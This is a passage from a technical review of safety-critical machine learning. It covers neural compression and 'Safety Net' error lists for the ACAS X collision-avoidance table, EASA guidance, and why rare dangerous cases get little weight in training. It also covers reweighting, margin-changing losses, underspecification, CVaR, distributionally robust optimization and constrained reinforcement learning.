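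The single large network trained with the asymmetric loss took fifty times as long to run as the table, so the researchers replaced it with 45 small networks and tested these in ten million simulated encounters. The small networks allowed about 1,850 near mid-air collisions, compared with about 1,470 for an updated version of the table. They also reversed their advice in 4.8 percent of encounters, compared with 2.7 percent for the updated table.

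Part of the problem was that the table penalized ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass close to each other. This made the score jump at the edge of the penalized region, and a network with continuous output can't easily reproduce a jump. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and used a formula to add it to the network's output instead.

The remaining problem came from the loss, which widened the gap between the best score and the others by pushing the best up and the rest down. The online costs, which designers use to adjust the system's behaviour without recomputing the table, were then often too small to change the network's choice. Adding the online costs before deciding which advisory the loss should treat as best solved this problem. After both changes, the networks allowed about 1,450 near-collisions, compared with the table's 1,470, a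 difference that could be due to chance. Reversals were still about 16 percent more frequent with the networks than with the table.

### Storing the network's mistakes

The final networks still differ from the table in places, and Julian and colleagues acknowledge that simulation can't guarantee correct behaviour in every situation. They suggest mathematical proof as a remedy. Existing tools can prove selected properties, for instance that a network always alerts when another aircraft is close, but the computation required grows quickly with network size.

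Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, use a more direct method. They train a network on the table, run it at every grid point, and record each point where it picks the wrong advisory, along with the correct one. In flight, the system first checks this list and uses the network only if the situation isn't on it. The combined system, called a Safety Net, therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point.

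Network accuracy now affects storage instead of correctness, since a less accurate network only needs a longer list of errors. The study used two simplified open-source systems inspired by early ACAS X prototypes. For turns, the networks were right at 99.65 percent of grid points on average, and the whole Safety Net took less than 5 megabytes. For climbs and descents, they were right at 97.77 percent, but that grid is much larger, so the Safety Net took 223 megabytes, nearly all of it for the list of errors. Both would fit on a current flight computer with 512 megabytes of memory.

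Christensen and colleagues used the whole table for both training and testing. This would normally invalidate the test because a network can memorize its training examples, but here memorizing is the aim, since the table lists every input the network has to handle. Designers of a pedestrian detector have no such list, so they can't store all its mistakes in advance.

The guarantee covers only the grid points. A real aircraft is almost always between them, so the Safety Net rounds its situation to the nearest one. An earlier Safety Net for ACAS Xu had a proof of agreement over continuous regions, but only for one fixed pair of speeds and one value of the time variable. The new networks also output only the best advisory. This rules out averaging scores when the other aircraft's position is uncertain, which was the reason for keeping scores in 2018.

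The simplified turning system also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Covering the full range of conditions would increase each part of the turning grid from about 54,000 points to roughly 1.2 billion. The study's storage figures are therefore a poor guide to how much storage a Safety Net for the real system would need.

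### European guidance on learned components

The method suits the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which wants evidence about how a component learned as well as how it performs. EASA calls this "learning assurance" in Issue 02 of its concept paper on artificial intelligence, published in 2024. In one objective, EASA asks developers for a numerical bound on how much worse a model may do on new inputs than on its training data. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA acknowledges in its guidance that statistical bounds are usually too loose for large networks, and Delseny and colleagues found the same. A Safety Net needs no such bound for inputs on the grid because the developers have checked every grid point.

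In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, extending it to reinforcement learning and to automation that works with no human present. The proposal splits the objective on new inputs into a bound derived in advance and a check of the finished model. Christensen and colleagues argue only that Safety Nets satisfy the check.

EASA is developing formal rules separately. In November 2025, it opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, according to AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). EASA drafted the proposed specifications in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and intends them to become a framework for all of aviation.

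### Errors in the costs and the models

A Safety Net treats the table as correct. If an alert has the wrong cost, or real pilots respond more slowly than in the model, the table will give bad advice and the Safety Net will reproduce it exactly.

Some evidence suggests that the table depends too much on its models. According to Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, validation studies simulated each encounter without errors in measured altitude, then added a random error to the final vertical distance between the aircraft. But an error during the encounter can change the advisory. In one of Stroeve's examples, two aircraft equipped with ACAS Xa are descending and only one pilot follows the advisories. Without sensor errors, the system reverses that pilot's advisory to a climb, and the aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart vertically. With sensor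 errors, it can advise a faster descent instead, and a near mid-air collision follows.

When Stroeve put the altitude errors inside the simulation, the estimated probability of a near-collision rose in encounters where an aircraft turned or changed its vertical speed. It rose by 6 to 8 percent for TCAS and by 10 to 63 percent for ACAS Xa, with the largest increase in encounters that involved only turns. This may be because the engineers had tuned ACAS Xa against simulations that used the simpler method, which made it less robust to errors those simulations left out.

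This doesn't show that ACAS Xa is less safe than TCAS. Without sensor errors and with standard pilot responses, it left considerably less risk than TCAS in the encounters with turns or changes in vertical speed. All the test encounters were also on course for a near-collision, and Stroeve didn't weight them by how often they occur, so the percentages don't translate into accident rates. For both systems, pilots' responses usually mattered more than sensor errors. In one simulated encounter, a pilot's late response caused a near-collision that didn't happen when the pilot ignored the advice.

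Stroeve concludes that regulators should validate such systems with models other than those the designers used for tuning. The costs themselves are harder to check because the published standard for ACAS Xa, which defines 362 algorithms over 489 pages, omits the cost function and the decision model used to produce the table. Manufacturers receive the finished table and can confirm that their software matches it, but they can't learn from the standard how many alerts the designers were willing to accept to prevent one near-collision.

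## Why rare errors barely affect training, and when reweighting helps

The ACAS X table has a separate entry for each situation, including those that aircraft rarely encounter. A neural network instead uses the same parameters for all its inputs, and the usual training objective weights each situation by its share of the data. Rare situations therefore have little influence on the parameters, even when a mistake in one can kill someone.

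### One case in 100,000

Suppose 1 in every 100,000 images shows a dangerous case, such as a person lying in the road. Model A is wrong on 0.5 percent of the common images and on every dangerous one. Model B is wrong on 0.6 percent of the common images and on none of the dangerous ones. In a test on ten million images, A makes about 50,100 errors and B about 60,000. An engineer who compares average error rates will pick A, although it is wrong on all 100 dangerous images.

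The engineer can correct this by counting each dangerous miss 1,000 times. A's weighted error is then 0.005 + 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.015, while B's is still 0.006. Any weight above about 100 puts B ahead. The weight can come from a cost ratio like those Elkan uses.

A weight of 1,000 has the same effect as making the dangerous case 1,000 times as common, which sometimes happens after deployment. According to the National Academies, statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by giving up accuracy on rare cases, so the error rate rises if those cases become common. Developers often see this when they train a medical imaging system at a university hospital and then install it at a hospital that mainly treats military veterans or rural patients. If the dangerous case made up 1 in 100 cases, model A's error rate would triple to 1.5 percent, and model B's would hardly change.

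### The curse of rarity

This comparison assumes someone has already found model B. To find it, the optimizer has to estimate the slope of the average loss from a limited batch of examples at each step. Liu and Feng (2022) explain in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* why this estimate is poor when only rare events carry useful information.

Let X be the slope of the loss on one example with respect to one parameter. Liu and Feng divide the examples into critical ones, which make up a small share ρ of the data, and normal ones, whose slopes cancel out on average. The optimizer can estimate the average slope from all n examples, or it can set the normal slopes to zero and keep only the critical ones:

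$$g_{all}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}X_i,\qquad g_{crit}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{critical}}X_i$$

Both estimates are right on average, but one is much noisier. Under an assumption explained below, their variances satisfy

$$\mathrm{Var}(g_{all})\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(g_{crit})$$

Suppose every critical example has a slope of +1, and normal examples have slopes of +1 or −1 with equal probability. If 1 example in 100,000 is critical, the true average slope is 0.00001. An estimate from 100,000 examples has a typical error of about 0.003, or about 300 times the true slope. Setting the normal slopes to zero cuts the typical error to 0.00001. The optimizer would need ten billion examples to match that error with the normal slopes left in.

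The factor 1/ρ holds only if the squared slope is independent of whether an example is critical, so that critical and normal examples have equally large slopes on average. Liu and Feng find this plausible at the start of training, when the parameters are random. It becomes less plausible as the model learns the common cases, because the slopes for those cases shrink while the slopes for mistakes on critical cases stay large. If the normal slopes in the example fell to ±0.01, the factor would drop from 100,000 to about 11. Without the independence assumption, the theorem guarantees only that removing the normal slopes adds no noise.

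Training on critical examples alone would give the optimizer misleading data if engineers kept only the crashes. Suppose cars braked early in 900 dangerous encounters and crashed in 30 of them, and braked late in 100 and crashed in 20. The crash records would contain more early braking than late braking, although cars that braked early crashed one-sixth as often. Liu and Feng therefore count near misses as critical events too, because they show which actions prevent a crash. They also leave out the part of a crash recording before the danger arose.

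Liu and Feng also point out that most studies of unbalanced image data have up to about 100 common examples for each rare one, whereas in driving the ratio can reach a million to one. The experiments described below therefore provide only limited evidence about safety, because none used data much more unbalanced than 100 to 1.

### Weights in a network that fits every example

Importance weighting means multiplying the loss on some examples by a chosen factor, and statisticians used it long before deep learning. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that it can have almost no lasting effect on a large neural network.

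Researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, the weights had no clear relation to that number. For an average test image, 82 percent of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78 percent of networks that differed only in their random starting values. Each weighted model's label was the majority vote of nine networks, which removes some of the random variation, but even extreme weights still hardly changed the result.

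Models A and B differ because each gives up accuracy somewhere, as small models often must. If an engineer fits a straight line to curved data, the line must miss some points, and the weights determine which. A network large enough to fit every training example does not have to make this trade-off. Its loss approaches zero on common and dangerous examples alike, so weighting the dangerous ones a thousand times more heavily still adds very little to the total loss.

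The remaining loss could still influence the boundary between the two classes. To see why the weights fade anyway, take a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of the input by a parameter and adds up the results. A positive total means "pedestrian" and a negative one "no pedestrian". Data are linearly separable if some such classifier gets every example right. Let d be an example's distance from the boundary and R the overall size of the parameters, so that the example's score has size R × d. Once the classifier is right on an example and the score is large, the logarithmic loss with weight w is approximately

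$$w\,e^{-Rd}$$

Doubling all the parameters leaves the boundary where it is but lowers the loss on every example, so the optimizer keeps increasing R. Suppose the nearest common example is at distance 1.0 with weight 1, and the nearest rare example is at distance 1.1 with weight 1,000. When R is 10, the rare example contributes 368 times as much to the loss as the common one. When R is 100, it contributes about 1/22 as much, despite its weight. As R grows, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the loss, so the optimizer moves the boundary away from them. In the limit, it reaches the maximum-margin boundary, whose distance to the nearest example is as large as possible.

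Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain simply, in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, why this boundary can't depend on the weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as putting three copies of it in the training set. The copies lie at the same point, so they don't change the distance from any boundary to its nearest example, or which boundary is best.

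Unlike reweighting, removing examples can change which points are nearest the decision boundary. When Byrd and Lipton left out part of one class during training, the networks assigned more test images to the other. Weighting the remaining examples more heavily did not restore the balance.

Later work extended the argument beyond linear classifiers. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) provided a formal theory of what Byrd and Lipton had observed. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) proves a similar result for a class of very large networks. Positive weights change the path of training, but the network still converges to a solution of the same maximum-margin problem. If the problem has several solutions, the weights may affect which one training reaches.

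The limit also depends on the optimizer. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that Adam, a widely used optimizer, can converge to different boundaries depending on whether it processes all the examples at once or one at a time. The theory behind Byrd and Lipton's work didn't cover Adam, although the effect of the weights also faded when they used Adam in their experiments.

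These results concern very long training, and many engineers stop much sooner. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Engineers typically train BERT on such a task for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. A team that stops after three or four epochs may therefore see a large effect from its weights, but may lose it by training longer.

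Elkan's method, which trains without weights and applies the costs afterwards, avoids this problem but needs accurate probabilities. As R grows, the network's probabilities move towards 0 and 1 even for inputs it gets wrong. Byrd and Lipton note that during long training, the logarithmic loss on new data can rise while the number of errors still falls. The engineer would then have to recalibrate the network before setting a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

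A related problem can occur in reinforcement learning. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions about driving scenes. For each question, the training method compared eight of the model's answers and reinforced those with above-average rewards. By the end of 500 training steps, all eight answers to each question earned the same reward, so the comparison provided no training signal, whether the answers were all correct or all wrong. The paper recommends continuous rewards or larger weights on questions about hazards. Larger weights alone would not help here, because a question's weight multiplies all eight rewards equally and leaves them tied.

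### Early stopping and worst-group training

If loss weights matter early in training and their effect fades later, engineers can stop training before it fades. To study this early period, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but couldn't tell the two rare ones apart until step 183. With the weighted loss, it had learned all the distinctions by about step 70.

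They explain this delay with a simplified model. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones (R is now a ratio of examples), the model takes about √R times as long to learn to tell the rare classes apart as the common ones. With R = 10, that is about 3.2 times as long, compared with 4.6 in the experiment. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of each class's frequency remove the delay but don't change the final result. If the formula held at a ratio of 100,000, learning the rare classes would take about 316 times as long. An engineer who stopped training an unweighted network once its average accuracy levelled off might stop long before it had learned the rare case.

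Regularization also keeps the network from fitting every training example. Its most common form, L2 regularization, penalizes the squared size of the parameters, which stops R from growing indefinitely and lets the weights keep some of their influence. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization partly restored the effect of the weights, while dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. This fits the margin argument, because dropout does not penalize large parameters.

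But a weight's effect now depends on the strength of the penalty. If engineers set a weight of 1,000 because a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the trained network may not reflect that ratio. Byrd and Lipton left open whether there is a principled way to choose the penalty or the stopping time for a given set of weights.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tried an objective that adjusts the weights as training proceeds. They divided the training examples into groups, measured the average loss in each, and trained the network to lower the largest of these averages:

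$$\min_{w}\;\max_{g}\;\hat{R}_g(w)$$

Here w is again the network's parameters, and R̂_g is the average loss in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises that weight while the group's loss is high.

They built one of their datasets, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a network can do well on average by looking at the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognize hair colour, and the smallest group was blond men. In MultiNLI, the network had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction in these data, and the smallest group was sentences that contained such a word but did follow from the other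 sentence.

The table gives accuracy on new examples from whichever group the network handled worst.

| | Ordinary training, full length | Worst-group training, full length | Ordinary training, stopped early | Worst-group training, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

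After full-length training, the networks were right on at least 99 percent of training examples in every group. Worst-group training therefore had almost nothing left to improve, and it made little or no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues report no improvement in this setting, but their figures show a gain of 17 points on Waterbirds. The failures came from poor generalization. The networks had fitted the few rare training examples without learning to recognize new ones.

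Stopping early made ordinary training much worse for the rare groups in the two image datasets. The network could no longer fit all the training examples, and the average loss favoured the common groups, as it favours model A. Worst-group training could now change the trade-off between groups. It raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 79 points compared with ordinary training stopped at the same stage, while average accuracy fell by about 1 to 3 points.

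A strong L2 penalty worked about as well on the images. With a penalty 10,000 times the default, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6 percent, versus 21.3 percent for ordinary training with the same penalty. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help. Networks tend to generalize worse from small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues added a term proportional to 1/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5 percent. Average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

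Fixed weights also did well once the researchers tuned the penalty and stopping time. Weighting each group inversely to its frequency gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0 percent on Waterbirds and 83.3 percent on CelebA, compared with 91.4 and 88.9 percent for worst-group training. But on MultiNLI, fixed weights reached only 64.8 percent, slightly below ordinary training, because training seems to have focused on the rare group at the expense of the others. Worst-group training avoids this by shifting weight to whichever group is currently doing worst.

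Both methods require someone to identify the groups in advance and label every training example. They also need enough examples in each group to learn from. CelebA contains 1,387 images of blond men, nearly 1 percent of the dataset. If a dangerous case occurred once in 100,000 examples, a dataset the size of CelebA would contain one or two, and a network could fit those without learning to recognize the next one. Later sections return to objectives that target the largest losses without predefined groups.

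Engineers can also train a large network normally, then retrain only its last layer with some examples weighted more heavily than others. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose these weights when the last layer has too few parameters to fit every example, so that fitting some examples better again means fitting others worse.

### Losses that change the margins

Researchers have also designed losses that still favour the rare class when the network fits everything. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, compared three ways to modify the logarithmic loss and combined them in one formula:

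$$L=\omega_y\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\iota_y}\,e^{-\Delta_y\,y f(x)}\big)$$

The label y is +1 or −1, and f(x) is the network's score. The parameter ω is an ordinary weight, ι adds a constant to the exponent, and Δ multiplies the score. All three can differ between classes.

Late in training, the loss on an example at distance d is about ω e^ι e^(−ΔRd), where R is again the size of the parameters. The factors ω and e^ι only multiply the loss, so their influence fades as R grows, while Δ changes how fast the loss falls with distance. If Δ is 0.5 for the rare class and 1 for the common class, a rare example at distance 2 has the same exponential term as a common example at distance 1. Kini and colleagues proved that, with these values, training a linear classifier on separable data places the boundary twice as far from the nearest rare example as from the nearest common one. New rare examples may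 look somewhat different from those in the training set, and the extra distance makes them more likely to fall on the correct side. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) extends the result to classifiers that also learn a constant offset.

The same Δ does harm at the start of training, when all scores are still zero, because a Δ of 0.5 then halves the rare class's influence on the parameters. Kini and colleagues therefore use ι to compensate during this phase.

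The results on Waterbirds fit the theory. After 300 epochs, the ordinary loss gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.1 percent. Using only the constant ι raised it to 70.1 percent, using only the multiplier Δ raised it to 75.4 percent, and using both raised it to 76.7 percent. The multiplier combined with worst-group training reached 79.9 percent.

The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, are less clear-cut. Kini and colleagues cut half of the classes to a hundredth of their original size and measured accuracy with every class counted equally. The ordinary loss scored 62.7 percent and ordinary weights 67.3 percent. The constant alone scored 78.2 percent, well above the multiplier alone at 73.3, and the two together scored 79.1. In theory, the constant should stop mattering only once the network fits the training data. In a related experiment, a network trained with the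 multiplier alone was only about 93 percent accurate on its training images after 200 epochs. After 300 epochs, its test accuracy had nearly caught up with that of a network trained with the combined loss. Kini and colleagues also tuned their settings on the same images they used to measure accuracy, so all the tuned figures are probably somewhat too high.

In the exponential formula, the loss falls so steeply with distance that it overwhelms the weight. Wang and colleagues kept ordinary weights but replaced the steep part of the loss with one that falls like 1/(Rd). In the earlier example, the rare example at distance 1.1 with weight 1,000 then contributes 909 times as much as the common one, whatever the value of R. Weights therefore keep influencing the boundary however long training lasts.

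They tested this on images of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training data, and on a small part of CelebA. All the networks fitted their training data. Networks trained with the weighted version of the new loss were up to 9 percent more accurate than those trained with the weighted logarithmic loss. The new loss performed about as well as the best existing methods, though the combined loss of Kini and colleagues beat it by 2 points on cats and dogs after extensive tuning. Discarding images of the common class until the classes were equal in size was also highly competitive.

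In Wang and colleagues' theoretical analysis, a good weight for the rare class is about the cube of the imbalance. With 10 common examples for each rare one, the weight should be about 1,000. At 100,000 to 1 the formula gives 10¹⁵, far outside anything they tested. The best weight in the networks they analyze depends on the geometry of training as well as on how much worse one error is than another. An engineer can start from the relative severity of the errors, but has to choose the final weight by measuring errors on separate data with enough of the rare cases.

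Changing the margins may also fail when the imbalance is extreme. *Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information* (2024) argues that the multiplier helps with examples that the network classifies correctly by a narrow margin. In very unbalanced data, the network is likely to misclassify rare examples, and for those the multiplier may make things worse.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

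All these methods need at least some training examples of the rare case. If there are none, the loss doesn't determine how the network behaves in that case, and something arbitrary may. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

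Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and other random choices in training. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests on images altered in ways the networks had not trained on. On heavily pixelated images, accuracy averaged 19.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large.

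Ordinary test accuracy gave little indication of which copies would do better on the altered images, so an engineer couldn't have used it to choose among them. Rare cases also have little effect on accuracy. Getting a 1-in-100,000 case always right instead of always wrong changes overall accuracy by 0.001 percentage points, a hundredth of the variation between random seeds.

Larger models and more data did not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with 30 copies of a much larger classifier, pretrained on 300 million images. The copies averaged 86.2 percent accuracy on ordinary images, again with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On images with heavily altered contrast, they averaged 46.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

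D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in medical models designed for real use. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on these photographs than on the standard test set. They also trained ten copies of a model for skin conditions, whose accuracy on one skin type varied more than chance would easily explain, though they describe that result as exploratory.

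Two of the retinal models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A hospital that set a decision threshold using the familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either model. If it later bought the fifth camera, the same threshold could have produced different rates of missed disease depending on which model it had installed.

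## Objectives that target the worst cases

Worst-group training protects only the groups engineers have named in advance. Some other objectives target the largest losses wherever they occur, and others still minimize the average loss but add a limit on harm.

### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. Suppose a model has a loss of 1,000 with probability 1 in 10,000 and a loss of 0.1 otherwise. Its mean loss is about 0.2, but its CVaR for the worst 1 percent of cases is about 10.1, because one in a hundred of those cases has a loss of 1,000. A model with a loss of 0.3 on every case is worse by mean loss but much better by CVaR.

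CVaR also has a form that suits an optimizer:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_t\Big[\,t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-t,\,0)\big]\Big]$$

The best t is the cut-off where the worst share begins. In the example it is 0.1, and the formula gives 0.1 + 100 × 0.0001 × 999.9, which is again about 10.1.

During training, the optimizer computes the loss on every example in a batch, finds the cut-off, and adjusts the parameters using only the examples with losses above it. Glassner, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system*, tried this at General Motors with a network that learned to drive in a racing simulator by imitating a rule-based driver. Most of the recorded driving was on straight road. After ordinary training, they made one more pass through the data, using only losses above the 90th percentile. On unfamiliar tracks with parked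 cars, the collision rate fell from 0.83 per 100 miles to zero, but the network became slightly less accurate on easy cases.

The final network drove about 480 miles, over which the earlier rate would have produced about four collisions. The improvement is therefore probably real, but the test provides little evidence about rarer accidents, and the simulator had no moving traffic. Other design changes made a bigger difference. Having the network predict a path instead of steering and braking commands reduced collisions from 183 to 12.7 per 100 miles. Also training it to estimate distances to cars and lane markings reduced them to 0.83.

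Training on the worst 10 percent of losses discards nine tenths of each batch, because a small change in a loss below the cut-off doesn't change the average of the losses above it. The waste grows as the target gets rarer. If an engineer cares about the worst 1 case in 10,000, only about 1 in 40 batches of 256 examples contains such a case.

The waste is greater in reinforcement learning, because each example is a whole run of the task. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, collected 20 runs per update, so training on the worst 10 percent used only two of them. One of their tests was a maze with two routes, a short one across a square with a highly variable reward and a longer, safe one. Ordinary CVaR training never produced a policy that solved the maze. Early in training, the worst runs all had the same low score. Each update depends on how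 far the bad runs fall below the cut-off, so the updates were zero. A run that happened to reach the goal didn't help, because it scored too high to be in the worst 10 percent.

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every run but reduces any total reward above a threshold to that threshold. The optimizer can then learn from successful runs without gaining anything from exceptionally lucky ones. Luo and Delage instead added a second objective that improves individual percentiles of the total reward and lets the agent learn from all the data. In the maze, both methods learned to reach the goal, but only Luo and Delage's method settled on the safe route in all ten repetitions, even though the researchers gave return capping the ideal threshold. Their method also avoided the risky areas most reliably in two other simulated tasks. The researchers had placed the risk in a known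 area that the agent could visit often, so these tests don't show that either method can handle a danger the agent has hardly ever encountered.

Theory also suggests that targeting rarer outcomes takes much more data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) studies reinforcement learning that applies CVaR at every step. The number of samples in its general guarantee grows with the inverse square of the share of worst outcomes targeted, so moving from the worst 10 percent to the worst 0.1 percent multiplies that number by 10,000.

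Mislabelled images also collect in the tail of the loss distribution. Suppose annotators mislabel 1 image in 200, and the dangerous case occurs once in 100,000 images. If a detector correctly gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.99 but the image is labelled "no pedestrian", the loss is 4.6. The loss is the same if the detector gives a correctly labelled pedestrian a probability of 0.01. The data contain 500 mislabelled images for every dangerous one, and the loss alone can't distinguish them. Once the detector is good, mislabelled images make up about half of the worst 1 percent, and training on them pushes the detector to reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

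CVaR also doesn't distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones unless the loss does. Models A and B in the previous section were each wrong on less than 1 percent of images. If every error counts as 1, the worst 1 percent contains all of a model's errors, so its average is 100 times the overall error rate. Model A still scores better, although it misses every dangerous case. Engineers therefore need to decide how much each kind of error should count before CVaR can help. Like worst-group training, CVaR has almost nothing left to improve once a large network fits every training example.

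### The worst case over plausible distributions

Worst-group training is one form of distributionally robust optimization. The engineer chooses a set 𝒰 of distributions that the system might plausibly meet, and training lowers the expected loss under the worst of them:

$$\min_w\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L(f_w(x),y)\big]$$

As in worst-group training, the optimizer alternates between two steps. It shifts weight towards the highest losses as far as the set of distributions allows, then lowers the weighted loss. Worst-group training is the special case in which the set contains every mixture of the groups. CVaR at 1 percent is another special case, in which the set contains every distribution that makes no case more than 100 times as common as in the training data. The worst such distribution consists entirely of the 1 percent of cases with the highest losses.

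Reweighting can't add situations missing from the data, so engineers can choose a set that also allows small changes to each input, such as a slightly darker image. But they have to decide which changes are plausible.

Designers also have to decide how large the set should be, and a large set makes the system too cautious. If they want the braking car to stay safe even when people are 100 times as common as the detector's outputs imply, they must lower its braking threshold from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million. If the detector's outputs are in fact accurate, the car will make nearly a million needless stops for each person it finds at that threshold.

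Engineers can use training data from one city to estimate how much chance variation to expect there, but not how different the next city will be. The maximum also doesn't account for how likely each distribution is, so a mixture that engineers find barely plausible can determine the result. Deng and colleagues studied the extreme version, in which the objective is the lowest possible total reward. If every trip has some chance of a crash, however small, a car trained this way should learn to stay parked. A single wrong label can also dominate training at that extreme. Glassner and colleagues similarly warned that minimizing the largest loss may be sensitive to outliers.

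### Limits on expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning separates safety from performance. The designer defines a cost C that counts unsafe behaviour during a run, such as the number of steps spent too close to an obstacle, and sets a limit d on its average. If R is the total reward and π is the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C]\le d$$

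A common method maximizes E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), where R is the reward, C is the cost, and d is the limit on average cost. Training raises the penalty λ when the measured average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The designer chooses the limit, and training searches for the penalty that achieves it.

The limit applies to the average cost, so it permits rare disasters. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that has zero cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a limit of 25, although one run in ten has a cost of four times the limit. A policy with rarer but worse disasters can have the same average, for example if it has a cost of 100,000 once in 10,000 runs and zero in the rest. The penalty depends only on the average, so it treats the two policies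 alike.

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on simulated robots that had to reach targets or press buttons without touching hazards. The safety cost limit was 25 per run, and the average cost of the worst 10 percent of runs was 4.4 to 18.2 times that limit. But in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, the overall average cost also exceeded the limit, so most of these results show algorithms failing to meet the limit they were given. The one algorithm that met it had an average cost of 19, but an average of 139 in its worst 10 percent of runs. It met the limit partly because it did little of the task, earning a reward of 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best algorithms.

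Stricter methods were then tested on the same kind of task, including one that estimated the worst costs separately for each situation. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero, but the average of the worst 10% of costs stayed above about 130. In simulations of running robots with a speed limit, by contrast, several methods kept the worst runs within the limit without losing much reward. One of these methods penalized only the average predicted cost.

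A limit on the average can be enough if the agent can easily find behaviour that is both safe and successful. One policy for a running robot was safe in all 200 test runs and still earned a high reward. On a button-pressing task, only 7 percent of runs were safe. Tetteh and Fleming caution that every success came from running tasks and every failure from navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the pattern.

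### Limits on the probability of a violation

Safety standards usually limit how often something bad happens, and a designer can write such a limit directly. If a run has steps 0 to T, the requirement is

$$P(\text{every step from } 0 \text{ to } T \text{ is safe})\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that using this limit directly can give a better trade-off between safety and performance than limiting total cost, but training with it is much harder. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) considers a related limit on the probability that total cost exceeds a threshold. Whether a policy meets that limit depends on how many runs fall just above or below the threshold, so a small error in the model of the environment can make an unacceptable policy look acceptable.

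In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) found that learning tended to stall when they used the probability directly. They suspect the signal was too sparse, since each run gives only one yes or no. They replaced it with a cost at every step, and how that cost is defined matters a great deal.

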